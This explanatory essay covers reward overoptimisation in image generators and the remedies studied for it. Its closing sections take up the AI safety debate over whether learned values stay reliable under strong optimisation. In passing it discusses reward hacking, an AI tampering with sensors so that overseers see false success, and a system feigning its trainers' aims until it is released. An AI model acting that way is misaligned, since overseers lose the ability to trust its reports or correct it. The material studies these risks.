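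| Training | Realism, 1B model | Looks, 1B model | Realism, 7B model | Looks, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPSv2 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPSv2 and artifact detector | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Adding the detector raised realism in both models but reduced the gain in looks. Hong and colleagues attribute the reduction to less exaggerated colour. Realism also improved when they added the detector to the other three settings.

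The first two rows complicate the account of HPSv2's harm, because training on HPSv2 alone raised GPT-4o's mark for the smaller model's realism. It did so despite producing malformed objects and garish colours. Only the larger model, which started higher, became less realistic. An imperfect score can apparently improve a weak generator while damaging a better one.

The evidence that the detector helps comes from scores given by other models. GPT-4o and the detector are both vision-language models and may overlook the same faults, so a comparison by people would be stronger evidence. The detector also scored the damaged image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs. Because its score is now a training target, further training could favour the kinds of damage it misses.

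### Blind spots, spurious features and magnified noise

The experiments point to several causes, which call for different repairs.

A blind spot is a fault that doesn't change the score, so training does not directly encourage or discourage it. Suppose a change to the weights makes colours brighter, which adds 0.5 points to the average score, but also deforms the hands in one picture in ten. If deformed hands don't affect the score, training will make the change. If each picture with deformed hands lost 10 points, they would lower the average by 1 point, more than the brighter colours add, and training would avoid the change. HPSv2's near-random choices in Hong and colleagues' test suggest a blind spot for malformed objects, and adding a detector for them is a sensible repair.

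A spurious feature raises the score without making the picture better, so training pushes the generator towards it. Saturation under HPSv2 is the clearest example, though it is spurious only past a certain point, because people do like some extra colour. Matched pairs can help to distinguish spurious features from blind spots. If two images differ only in one fault, a score that is blind to the fault will have an accuracy near 50%, whereas one that rewards it will be well below 50%. Hong and colleagues' pairs weren't matched that closely, so the aesthetic predictor's 42% accuracy doesn't show which feature it was rewarding.

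Wang and colleagues propose that the training method is another cause. Reward models often give nearly equal scores to images from the same prompt. If four images score 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.0011, gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35 give the same advantages. Training therefore gives a difference of 0.003 the same weight as one of 0.15, which Wang and colleagues call an illusory advantage.

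If the small differences were purely random, they would largely cancel out over thousands of groups. They do more harm when they share a slight bias. Suppose two equally good images differ only in brightness, and the score is always 0.001 higher for the darker one. After the division, their advantages are +1 and −1, so every such pair pushes the generator towards darkness as strongly as a pair with a large difference in score would. Wang and colleagues saw this kind of drift when they trained FLUX.1-dev on UnifiedReward. The score rose steadily while the pictures became unnaturally dark. The problem should grow as a generator loses variety, because the images in a group then differ less in ways that matter.

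Wang and colleagues replaced the scores with win rates. A vision-language model compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. They argue that this helps because win rates are spread more widely than scores. But the method also divides the win rates by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the wider spread. In a group of four with a clear order, the win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Any improvement has to come from ranking the images better or from ignoring the size of the gaps between scores.

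On Wang and colleagues' own test of whether images follow their prompts, FLUX.1-dev scored 69.5 after training on win rates, 63.6 after training on UnifiedReward's scores, and 61.3 with neither. Training on win rates also avoided the dark style. However, the model that compared the pairs was different from the one that gave the single scores, so the improvement over UnifiedReward's scores could come from the win rates, a better judge, or both.

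Magnified noise can't explain all the failures. DRaFT doesn't divide scores by the spread within a group, but it still produced exaggerated colours and near-identical images.

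## Methods for limiting overoptimisation

Engineers cannot tell from the learned score when people stop liking the changes, so they either limit how far the generator can move from the base model or change what the training rewards.

### A penalty on distance from the base model

The usual limit is a KL penalty. Instead of the average score alone, training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(new model, base model)

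Here E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the new model's images, and β is the number of points subtracted for each nat of divergence from the base model. If training finds the exact optimum, it multiplies each image's frequency by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). When one image scores a point higher than another, the ratio of its frequency to the other's is therefore multiplied by e² ≈ 7.4 if β is 0.5, and by about 22,000 if β is 0.1.

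In the saturation example, people's true preference was 2s − s², while the reward model scored every picture at s. Suppose the base model's pictures vary around s = 0 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The optimum moves the whole curve to a new average of 0.25/β:

| β | Average added saturation | KL divergence | Gain in learned score | Gain in true preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
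| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.125 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.083 | 3 | 18 | 3 | −3 |

The penalty only changes where on the curve training stops, not how accurate the score is. Finding a good β still requires asking people to judge the images.

Shekhar and Zhang (2025), in *ROCM*, found the same rise and fall with real images. They trained consistency models, which make a picture in a few large steps (eight in this case), so the score's gradient can pass back through all of them. At each step, the new model and the base model draw from normal distributions with the same spread σ but different means, which gives the divergence a simple form:

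KL at one step = ‖μ_new − μ_base‖²/(2σ²)

They added this up over the steps. With a large β, people's preference for the new images was close to the reward model's prediction. As β shrank, the predicted preference increasingly exceeded the actual one. Human preference peaked at β = 0.0001 and fell as β shrank further, while the predicted preference kept rising.

That value of β is no guide for other projects, because the best value depends on the units of the score and on how the engineers measure divergence. Shekhar and Zhang tried four measures of divergence, and the best values of β ranged from 0.00005 to 2,000.

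The penalty also raised most of the scores that training had not targeted. After training on HPSv2, the average ImageReward score was 0.65 with the KL penalty and 0.30 without it, compared with 0.02 for the base model. The average LAION score, however, was slightly lower with the penalty (6.39) than without it (6.54). When Shekhar and Zhang trained on the LAION predictor for too long, the unpenalised model produced incoherent images. The penalised models still produced legible images, but with poor backgrounds, and the style of the faults differed between divergence measures.

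### Rare images with large errors

KL divergence is an average, so a model can stay within a modest limit while making a few images vastly more common. In the earlier example, the reward model overrates the terrible image C, which makes up 1 in 100,000 images. Choosing the best of 64 images gives a divergence of 3.2 nats and makes C at most 64 times as common, or 0.064% of the output. A different model with the same divergence could produce C a third of the time.

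Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the penalty can fail badly. They split the learned score into true utility and an error, and examine how often large errors occur among the base model's outputs. The error is heavy-tailed if its frequency falls only slowly as its size increases.

Suppose the chance of an error above M points is 1/M². One image in 10¹⁸ then has an error above a billion points. A new model that produces such images one time in a million raises its average score by at least 1,000 points while diverging by only about 0.00003 nats. With any ordinary β, the penalty would be too small to discourage this, even though the other 999,999 images in every million are no better than before. With still rarer images that have larger errors, the gain in score can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero.

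If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of an error above M falls roughly as exp(−M²/2). Making images with such errors a noticeable share of the output then gains only about 2/M points per nat. With β at 0.25, the penalty exceeds the gain for errors above about 8 points. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed like this and independent of true utility, weakening the penalty keeps raising true utility. The reward models they measured appeared to have light tails, but were for language.

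An image score like PickScore multiplies the similarity between two embeddings by a fixed factor, so it has a ceiling and its errors can't grow without limit. The theorem's independence assumption is harder to defend. In the saturation example, the error is s² − s, which is largest where the pictures are worst. The peak in human preference reported by Shekhar and Zhang suggests that something similar happens in practice, because preference should have kept rising under the theorem's conditions.

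### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes a rule that limits how much more common each single output can become. A quantilizer ranks the base model's images for a prompt by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random according to how often the base model makes them. With q = 0.01, it picks from the top 1%. Each image in that group becomes 1/q = 100 times as common, and the rest never appear. For any kind of harm that is never negative, it follows that

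expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base model

The bound holds whatever errors the score contains. If image C carries a loss of 12 points and makes up 1 in 100,000 of the base model's images, the expected loss from C is at most 100 × 12/100,000 = 0.012 points per image, however highly the reward model scores it.

Best-of-100 selection also makes no image more than 100 times as common as it is in the base model's output. On average, its winner outranks 99.0% of the base model's images, while the quantilizer's pick outranks 99.5%. Taylor showed that no other rule achieves a higher expected score under the same limit. A program can approximate the quantilizer by generating 1,000 images and picking one of the ten best at random.

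The guarantee depends on how rarely the base model produces faults. At q = 0.01, a quantilizer can make a fault up to 100 times as common. Xu and colleagues' annotators found distorted or missing body parts in about 21% of images, and 100 times that rate is more than 100%, so the bound doesn't limit such faults. Even a fault in one image out of 200 could rise to one in two. The bound also covers only harm that adds up image by image, which excludes a loss of variety. If engineers train a generator to imitate a quantilizer's choices and repeat the process, the factors multiply, so a rare image could become a million times as common after three rounds at q = 0.01.

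### Win rates within a group

Pref-GRPO, the method from Wang and colleagues that rewards win rates instead of raw scores, gives image i in a group of G images the reward

wᵢ = (number of other images in the group that i beats)/(G − 1)

A group of eight has 28 pairs to compare, which raised the time spent on rewards from three seconds per training step to seven.

Wang and colleagues also ran a control to separate the effect of the win rates from that of the judge. UnifiedReward scored the images as usual, but training used the scores only to decide which image won each pair. This raised FLUX.1-dev's result on their prompt-following test from 63.6 to 64.3, compared with 69.5 for the separate judge, so most of the measured gain came from the judge. However, the drift towards dark pictures was much weaker in the sample images when training used win rates.

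It isn't obvious why converting scores to win rates helped. If the reward model always scores the darker of two otherwise equal images slightly higher, the darker one still wins. But win rates limit the influence of a single extreme score. For scores of 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.350, the top image has an advantage of 1.73 under the usual formula and 1.34 with win rates. An image with an unusually high score therefore has less effect on training.

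Wang and colleagues also reversed 10% of the judge's verdicts at random, and the result fell only from 69.5 to 67.9. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over many comparisons, so a judge that consistently favours the glossier picture would be a harder test.

Win rates also make sense when preferences form a cycle, which no fixed set of scores can fit. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai et al., 2026) treats training as a game between two versions of a generator. Each is trained to make images that people prefer to the other's, while a KL penalty keeps both near the base model. The game is at equilibrium when neither version can do better by changing. If three images form a cycle in which each beats the next 70% of the time, and there is no penalty, the equilibrium is to make all three equally often, whereas maximising a single score may produce only one of them. The method drops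 the Bradley–Terry assumption, but if a learned model is used to pick the winning image, training can still exploit that model's mistakes.

### Several scores at once

An ensemble scores each image with several reward models and uses the average or the lowest score. Suppose three models score image C at 3, 0 and −8. The average is −1.7 and the lowest is −8, so either rule would reject C, although the first model gives it a positive score. Using the lowest score is a rough version of pessimistic choice that uses disagreement between models as a proxy for uncertainty about the weights.

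Combining models' scores works only when the models make different mistakes. Wang and colleagues trained a generator on the sum of HPSv2's and CLIP's scores, and it scored 61.8 on their prompt-following test, compared with 58.8 when trained on HPSv2 alone and 61.3 before this training. Adding CLIP reduced the visible faults but did not remove them. CLIP helped because it learned from captions instead of preferences. Like HPSv2, other preference models give richly coloured images higher scores, so adding them would probably do little to reduce the oversaturation.

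### Retraining the reward during optimisation

Engineers can also correct the reward model while the generator is learning to exploit it. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, did this with a set of reference images. The references were not photographs: Qwen-Image, a stronger generator, made eight for each prompt. Training of the weaker generator, Stable Diffusion 3, went ahead on PickScore as usual until its images scored higher on average than the references. The researchers took this as a sign of reward hacking and adjusted the last two layers of PickScore's image network to reduce

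loss = −log R(reference image) − log(1 − R(generated image))

where R is the reward model's output, read as the probability that an image is a reference.

Suppose the references in the saturation example have s = 1. Once the generator's images exceed that value, they score higher than the references, and the reward model learns during retraining that extra saturation marks an image as generated. This correction applies to any difference the network can detect, so nobody has to identify saturation as the problem in advance.

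In comparisons on 100 prompts, twelve expert judges preferred these images for quality over those from ordinary PickScore training 70% of the time. The average PickScores were almost the same, at 22.78 and 22.82, compared with 21.70 for the base model. Training with a KL penalty instead raised the average to only 21.84, which suggests that the chosen β was too large for the model to learn much and that a smaller one might have worked better.

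PickScore's bias remained, and the images still lost some quality compared with the base model's. Mao and colleagues therefore replaced PickScore with DINO, a vision network trained without preference data, and added a small classifier trained to distinguish reference images from generated ones. Judges preferred the look of the resulting images to that of the base model's images 72% of the time, and quality and fit with the prompt also improved. Judges also preferred the new images to those from a generator trained directly to imitate references more than 70% of the time.

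The DINO version no longer uses human choices. It rewards images for resembling Qwen-Image's pictures, so it can't correct a fault those pictures share, and it doesn't help users who dislike their style.

### Votes and checklists in the Arena study

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* combines several kinds of reward and tests the result on the public. The study comes from Arena, a company that ranks generators by blind votes from visitors to its website. The reward model is Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model, with a scoring head. Arena trained it on about 5 million votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026, on images from more than 100 generators.

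The researchers used it to train two strong open generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared each trained version with its base model on 1,000 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers tested each run at five points during training and reported the best of the five.

At its best point, FLUX.2-dev trained on the votes alone won only 50.7% of comparisons, with a 95% interval of 48.0% to 53.3%. Ideogram-4 won 26.6%, although its training also rewarded legible text. The FLUX.2-dev images still looked good but left out more and more of what the prompts asked for. The reward model was trained on about nine times as many choices as PickScore, and the image models' training included a weak KL penalty, but neither prevented overoptimisation.

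A language model turned each of 10,000 training prompts into yes-or-no questions, about 18 per prompt, so that the reward would penalise images for omitting details in the prompt. For a colouring page with tiny skulls, one question asks whether there are skulls and another whether they are tiny. If the answer to the first is no, the second automatically counts as no. A vision-language model answers the questions about each image, and the reward is the share of yes answers.

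A second checklist covers things that should be absent, such as scenery that nobody requested. This checklist doesn't suit every prompt. Someone who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style may be glad of some flowers, while someone who asks for a spaceship with no background wants nothing else in the picture. A language model therefore acts as an intent gate, labelling each prompt strict, neutral or open, and the second checklist counts only for the strict ones, about 31% of prompts. Two of the researchers also labelled 400 prompts, and they agreed with the model on whether a prompt was strict in 89.5% of cases.

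The researchers put each reward on a common scale, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, and added them with equal weights. The table shows how often each version of FLUX.2-dev beat the base model, according to Gemini and to OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

| Rewards used in training | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| First checklist only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
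| Votes and first checklist | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Votes and both checklists, without the gate | 60.5% | 55.6% |
| Votes and both checklists, with the gate | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same, with fault detectors as vetoes | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| The same, with fault detectors as an added reward | 52.6% | 47.3% |

Optimising for the first checklist alone worked poorly, because the images lost detail and sometimes the requested style. Combining it with the votes gave the clearest improvement in the table, and the improvement appeared in both judges' scores. Adding the second checklist and its gate gained 5.3 points with Gemini as the judge, but only 0.4 with GPT-5.4. When PickScore replaced Arena's reward model, the same addition gained 0.4 points with Gemini and 7.4 with GPT-5.4.

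### The one-sided veto

The researchers next examined 205 failures of the gated version and found two recurring faults. Some images contained garbled text that nobody had requested, and others looked like photographs when the prompt asked for a drawn style. They gave a vision-language model a fixed question for each fault. To detect photographic drift, the model compares the new image with the base model's image for the same prompt, because a shift in style is hard to judge from one picture. This check applies only to prompts that specify a non-photographic style.

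Let z be an image's preference score on the common scale, and let v be 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. The veto changes the score to

z − v × max(z, 0)

Under the veto, an image scoring 1.5 drops to 0 if it contains garbled text, while one scoring −0.5 with the same fault keeps its score. An image without faults gets no bonus. When the researchers instead added the detectors' results to the total as another reward, a generator could gain points by passing the checks, even if the picture was dull. The veto version won 63.5% of comparisons and the additive version 52.6%. With PickScore as the preference score, the figures were 57.1% and 41.9%.

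These figures show that adding the detectors as a reward did harm, but not that the vetoes improved the generator overall, since the version without any detectors won 64.2%. The vetoes mainly changed why the generator won, with cleaner text accounting for 9% of wins with the vetoes and 3% without any detectors.

The two versions also failed on mostly different prompts. One clearly lost to the base model on 204 prompts and the other on 234, but only 92 prompts were in both groups. Averaging the two versions' changes to the generator's weights gave a model that won 66.0% of comparisons according to Gemini and 57.2% according to GPT-5.4.

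### More votes and live ratings

To see whether more votes help, the researchers repeated the gated training with earlier versions of the reward model, saved after it had learned from fewer votes:

| Votes used to train the reward model | Win rate against base FLUX.2-dev |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 53.7% |
| About 100,000 | 60.7% |
| About 500,000 | 61.1% |
| About 5.6 million | 64.2% |

The first tenfold increase in the number of votes added seven points, and the next 56-fold increase added 3.5. The intervals on the main results extend about 2.5 points either way, so the difference between 100,000 and 500,000 votes could easily be due to chance. All four runs also used the checklists, so the table doesn't show that more votes would have made training on votes alone work.

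The best evidence comes from blind votes by visitors to Arena's site. FLUX.2-dev was rated 1133 ± 14, and the averaged model was rated 1202 ± 13. Ideogram-4's rating rose from 1204 ± 4 to 1224 ± 13 with the checklists and the text reward but no vetoes, which put it above every other open model on the leaderboard. Under the usual Elo formula, gaps of 69 and 20 points correspond to win rates of about 60% and 53% against the base models. If the stated ranges are 95% intervals with independent errors, the gains are 69 ± 19 and 20 ± 14 points, so both are probably real, but the second could be very small.

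The two AI judges had predicted 66% and 57% for FLUX.2-dev, and 55% and 62% for Ideogram-4. GPT-5.4 was closer to the public for the first generator and Gemini for the second. This matters because most comparisons between remedies, including the one between vetoes and added rewards, rely on AI judges alone. Visitors rated only two of the trained versions of FLUX.2-dev, the gated one without detectors (1190) and the averaged one (1202). That 12-point gap could easily be due to chance.

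Each result comes from a single random seed, so the variation between runs is unknown. Gemini also chose the best point in each run on the same 1,000 prompts used for the reported win rates, which biases those rates somewhat upward. On 791 other prompts, the averaged model won 60.1%, the version with added detectors 46.7% and the one trained on votes alone 52.7%. The main methods ranked in the same order, but the full recipe's advantage over votes alone shrank from 15 points to 7. People did not check the questions in the first checklist.

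All six authors list Arena as an affiliation, and the company runs the leaderboard, owns the votes and trained the reward model on them. Blind voting limits bias in the ratings, but the generators learned from the same public that later rated them. An independent test with other users would show whether the images are better in general or mainly suit the taste of Arena's visitors.

### Known and unknown errors

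Arena's detectors, like Hong and colleagues' artifact detector, can only remove faults that someone has already seen. The researchers wrote them after studying the failures of one trained model, and a model that trains against them may develop other faults. The checklists are broader, because a language model writes new questions for each prompt, but they still miss any fault the questions don't cover. Asking people about ambiguous images can reveal a fault earlier, if the program finds the images that expose it.

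Of the methods described here, only a cap on how much more common optimisation can make any image usefully limits the harm from undiscovered errors. Quantilizers and best-of-n selection both have such a cap. A KL penalty gives a much looser one, as the case of image C shows. Retraining against reference images can correct faults that nobody has identified, but without any guarantee. Win rates and ensembles reduce the influence of some errors but do not limit the harm from the rest.

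A quantilizer's cap and a fault detector work better together than either does alone. Suppose 1 in 200 of the base model's images has a certain fault. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise that share to at most 50% of its output. If a detector first removes four fifths of the faulty images, only about 1 in 1,000 of the remaining images has the fault, and the limit drops to about 10%. The cap also applies to faults that nobody has thought of.

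This protection takes a lot of computation, because a quantilizer with q = 0.01 generates about 100 images for every one it delivers. It also can deliver only images that the base model already makes. Fine-tuning gave FLUX.2-dev its 69 points with one generated image per request. Developers who fine-tune instead give up the cap, so they need to keep showing new images to people during training and stop training when people's preference for those images starts to fall.

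## What image generators show about learning human values

People can stop training an image generator in time because its faults are visible in the pictures. A system that runs a company or plans a country's water supply would also need some measure of what people want, but its faults might take years to appear. In 2022, several AI safety researchers debated whether the success of image generators is a reason to expect machines to learn such a measure well, using computer-generated human faces as their test case.

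### Fragile values and fragile faces

The dispute goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. His 2009 essay "Value is Fragile" considers a utility function that leaves out one thing people care about. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) recounts his example of boredom. A utility function that omits it might rank highest a future in which one otherwise perfect moment repeats again and again.

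Leaving one value out of a utility function can make the result worthless. Suppose a machine can divide 10 units of effort between making life enjoyable (e) and making it varied (v), and the true value of the result is e × v. The best split is 5 and 5, which is worth 25. A machine whose utility function leaves out variety puts all 10 units into enjoyment, and the result is worth 0.

Yudkowsky also criticised the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's plan to have machines learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the result into more capable machines as their goal. Yudkowsky objected that a very powerful machine whose goal was to produce smiles would fill space with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that such a machine would read expressions better than any human and would not mistake a tiny picture for a happy person. Yudkowsky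 thought this confused understanding with motivation, since a machine could understand exactly what its designers had meant and still pursue whatever its learned score rewards.

Hibbard's recogniser is in effect a reward model with the HappyFaces problem, because smiling and being happy usually go together in its examples.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, replies that human faces could be called fragile too. A face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet the generator behind the website This Person Does Not Exist almost never makes one. She shows eight of its faces without picking out the good ones, and says she once saw one made of neon green goo. A person who writes down human values from memory may forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face may forget the nose. A network that learns from many examples is more likely to get everything slightly wrong. In the calculation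 above, a machine that maximises e^1.1 × v^0.9 chooses e = 5.5 and v = 4.5, which is worth 24.75, a loss of only 1%.

Small errors may also be harmless because human values span a range. People differ, and one person could reach different conclusions depending on how her reflection went. Grace argues that leaving the future to a machine whose values fell within that range would be no worse, on average, than leaving it to other humans. She makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and pretends to share its trainers' aims until they release it, because its real aims could be almost anything.

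Readers of her essay disagreed about what Yudkowsky had predicted. Some said he had always expected machines to understand human values and doubted only that they would act on them. Another quoted a 2008 essay in which he says the real problem is communication, because no training data can fully specify a category like "good". Networks now learn vague human categories much better than most people expected in 2008, which weakens the argument about communication but does little to settle whether a machine would act on what it understands.

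### The most face-like image

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to Grace: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". The website's generator is part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator estimates whether a picture is a real photograph. Soares meant the picture that a discriminator like this would score highest as a face, which he said looks monstrous.

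A reader, cfoster0, objected that nobody uses GANs this way. The website draws random numbers, runs the generator and shows the result, without maximising anything. One comment suggested instead reading "most face-like" as the face the generator makes from the most likely random numbers, which are all zero. With a GAN called StyleGAN2, this gives an ordinary face.

The most likely image, a typical sample and the highest-scoring image can all be very different. Suppose a generator always draws the same face, but each of 100 spots on the skin independently has a 10% chance of getting a freckle. Suppose also that a network has learned to tell these faces from plastic dolls, which never have freckles, and that each freckle adds one point to the network's score for the image. The most likely image has no freckles, a typical sample has about 10, and the highest-scoring image has 100.

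| Image | Freckles | Score | How often the generator makes exactly this image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest | 0 | 0 | 1 in 38,000 |
| Typical sample | about 10 | about 10 | 1 in 130 trillion, for ten freckles |
| Highest score | 100 | 100 | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ |

The most likely image has no freckles, because every spot is more likely to be blank than freckled. It is 3.5 billion times as likely as any particular image with ten freckles. But there are about 17 trillion ways to place ten freckles, so 13% of the generator's faces have exactly ten, and 97% have between 4 and 16. The face with the highest score has a freckle on every spot. The generator would almost never draw that face, and people might not accept it as normal.

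Selection and training give results in between. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 samples usually gives about 21 freckles. Training to the optimum with a KL penalty gives an average of 23 when β is 1 and nearly all 100 when β is 0.1.

StyleGAN2's ordinary face therefore doesn't refute Soares, and a monstrous maximum wouldn't mean that the website's faces are bad. The pixel searches support his prediction about what the maximum looks like, at least for ordinary networks. The best-scoring image in Freiberger and colleagues' search was unrecognisable, and Direct Ascent Synthesis, which drew recognisable pictures, stopped long before it could have found the maximum. His prediction might still fail for an adversarially trained network that scores faces.

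### Sampling and maximising

The most face-like image matters only if a powerful and useful AI system has to search for something similar. Several people in the discussion argued that it does. We want to choose between possible futures by scoring them, so the scoring function has to stay accurate under a strong search for high scores. Picking the most likely option wouldn't be enough, for example, for someone who wants a really good essay.

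Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein made a related argument in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (19 October 2022). They expect people to want AI systems that can do things humanity currently cannot, such as preventing every disease. A system that reliably achieved such a goal would have to find new methods, and they think most of these would include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people.

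Grace doubts that customers will want anything close to a maximiser. No real system can do the calculation needed to maximise expected utility exactly, and many could fall far short of it and still be useful. She imagines a robot that tidies a house using a huge set of reflexes and never looks for a new strategy. If maximising a slightly wrong utility function does harm, buyers who suffer some of that harm have a reason to choose less goal-directed systems. She notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She still expects more goal-directed systems than would be best for society, because some of the harm falls on people who are not the buyers.

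One commenter described a planner that would work like an image generator. A diffusion model would learn what realistic sequences of actions and events look like, a second network would score how good they are, and the program would sample plans that are both realistic and good. The commenter acknowledged that giving the second network more influence produces plans that score higher but are less realistic. But the danger of such a planner would differ from the one Soares described. It would fail by producing workable plans with terrible outcomes that the second network was too weak to recognize, much as an image generator might produce a perfectly realistic picture of a corpse when asked for a happy child.

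Changes in image generation since 2022 support parts of both arguments. Developers now regularly train generators against reward models, so cfoster0's point that nobody uses the networks this way is out of date. They do this because users want better pictures than a typical sample, as Soares's defenders would expect. But developers stop far short of the maximum reward, because they and their customers can see when the pictures get worse. This fits Grace's account of the incentives, which holds only as long as buyers notice the harm.

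### Doing better than the examples

Ege Erdil and Ronny Fernandez also debated Grace's essay in a recorded conversation, with Fernandez defending the face argument. In a later comment, Erdil argued that a system that only learns what people would do can be faster and cheaper than a person, but will repeat people's mistakes and won't find plans they would never think of. Jenner and Treutlein agree that the face example shows only that networks can sample from an existing distribution, and point out that there are no examples of superhuman performance to learn from.

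A model that learns from examples can still do better than the individual examples. It can learn the majority view, as Muttenthaler and colleagues' models did, and so avoid much of the random variation between people. Selecting from a generator's images can also improve on a typical sample, as it did with ImageReward, but it is limited to images the generator could already make.

To get far beyond ordinary plans, a program has to rely heavily on the score. Suppose 1 in a billion of a model's plans is good enough to solve some hard problem, and another 10 in a billion are bad plans with equally high scores. A program that generates many billions of plans and picks one of the top-scoring ones at random will pick a bad one 10 times out of 11. A diffusion planner that samples only from plans with top scores would do no better. The defence that generators only sample therefore works for the faces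 on the website, which nobody selected by score, but not for a planner that needs a score to find unusually good plans.

One of the critics proposed using images to test whether a generator can safely go beyond its training examples. Researchers would train a diffusion model on every kind of image except faces, then use a classifier to steer it towards faces. The critic predicted that good faces would be difficult or impossible to get and that the results would look nightmarish. If the model produced ordinary faces instead, that would be good evidence for safe generalization.

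The commenter who proposed the planner replied that it could learn from its own simulated plans as well as from human behaviour, and gradually move beyond what people have tried. The commenter added that humans seem to have little trouble planning for strange futures. As the planner moved beyond human experience, the judge would have to score plans unlike any that people had assessed, so whether this works depends on how the judge's errors change as the plans become stranger.

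### Where the errors fall

Jenner and Treutlein accept that some small errors in a utility function are harmless. Suppose the learned function U′ differs from the true function U by at most ε for every possible outcome. If s* is the best outcome and s′ is the one with the highest learned score, then

U(s*) − U(s′) ≤ [U′(s*) + ε] − [U′(s′) − ε] ≤ 2ε

The last step holds because U′(s*) can't exceed U′(s′). If the errors are small everywhere, the loss is small no matter how hard the system searches.

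They worry instead about a function that is nearly perfect in ordinary cases and badly wrong in a few. In their example, a system tampers with the sensors that people rely on, so everything looks fine when it isn't. People approve of what they see, so training on their approval rewards tampering as much as real success. Predicting people's answers perfectly would not help, because the answers are wrong. The buyer who can't tell whether a person painted a picture has the same problem.

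Image reward models are also more accurate on some kinds of images than others. HPSv2 predicts most ordinary choices correctly but does little better than chance on malformed objects. When Hong and colleagues trained a generator on HPSv2's score, it produced malformed objects. This is strong evidence for Jenner and Treutlein's point, because training moved the images towards cases where the score was unreliable.

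Grace expects a learned function to approach the true one as data grows, and results from the ranking company Arena partly support her. Reward models trained on more votes produced better generators, but training on the votes alone brought almost no gain, even with the full dataset. More votes reduce random error but don't correct errors that the voters or the network make every time.

Erdil also stressed the danger of rare errors. He would expect one or two in a million faces from the website to be very unrealistic, which hardly matters because someone can notice them and correct the generator. But a system that makes a million important decisions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, has a 63% chance of at least one disaster. Reporting the average quality of its decisions would hide this risk.

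Fernandez replied that he would still be much happier with such a system than with what he had feared, a machine whose every action serves some terrible goal. Erdil doesn't think that failure is the most likely one either. He expects systems that mostly do what people want but sometimes make very harmful mistakes, or that gradually distort what a civilisation values. The face argument seems most persuasive against the fear Fernandez started with. It is much less reassuring about rare errors, because it is based on a task where they do almost no harm.

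### From pictures to plans

In the conversation, Fernandez also came to see that people can judge almost perfectly whether a picture looks like a face, but often can't tell whether a plan will turn out well. He thinks Grace's argument moves the difficulty from the complexity of human values to extracting the information a system has. If an AI system guards a diamond, for instance, its owners want to know whether the diamond is really in the room, not just whether the camera shows it there.

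Newer evidence strengthens Grace's premise that networks can learn what faces look like. Ramaswamy and Chockler (2026), in *Harnessing Quantitative Creativity to Explore the Uncanny Valley of Synthetic Faces*, report that synthetic faces are increasingly hard to distinguish from real ones and that people are generally bad at it. Even the best automatic detectors score below 0.9 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed fakes and false alarms and has a perfect score of 1.

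The same evidence also illustrates the critics' worry. Synthetic portraits seem to show real people, and viewers often can't tell that they don't. Training a generator only on viewers' reactions would therefore do little to make it favour pictures of real people. This doesn't matter for a portrait in a video game, but when people judge a plan, the facts they can't see are usually the ones they care about most.

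Overoptimisation probably carries over from pictures to plans. In the saturation example, the score's error grew as training moved beyond familiar options, and nothing about that depends on pixels. Plans are less likely to have a counterpart to the coloured static that a pixel search finds, because the static comes from hundreds of thousands of values that each add a tiny amount to the score. A plan written in ordinary sentences has far fewer such values, although a plan consisting of detailed control signals for machines might have as many.

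The remedies are harder to carry over. Arena's researchers could base their fault detectors on past failures because those failures did no harm. The commenter who proposed the planner suggested testing systems in closed simulations and spending much more time evaluating plans than carrying them out. This should catch many failures, but only those that appear in the simulation and that someone can recognise.

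Erdil objected to quantilizers because people might themselves try to build a machine that maximises expected utility. If 1 in 1,000 of the human plans that a quantilizer learned from did this, then with q = 0.01 it could choose such a plan up to one time in ten. An image generator's mistakes affect only the picture, but this plan would create another system to which the cap doesn't apply.

Pictures could still provide a closer test than pictures of faces do if researchers could check a hidden fact about what they showed. For example, researchers could measure the damp in kitchen walls, photograph the kitchens, and train an editing program on people's choices between edited versions. They could then measure how often the program's most popular pictures still showed the damp, and whether telling people about it before they chose changed what the program learned.
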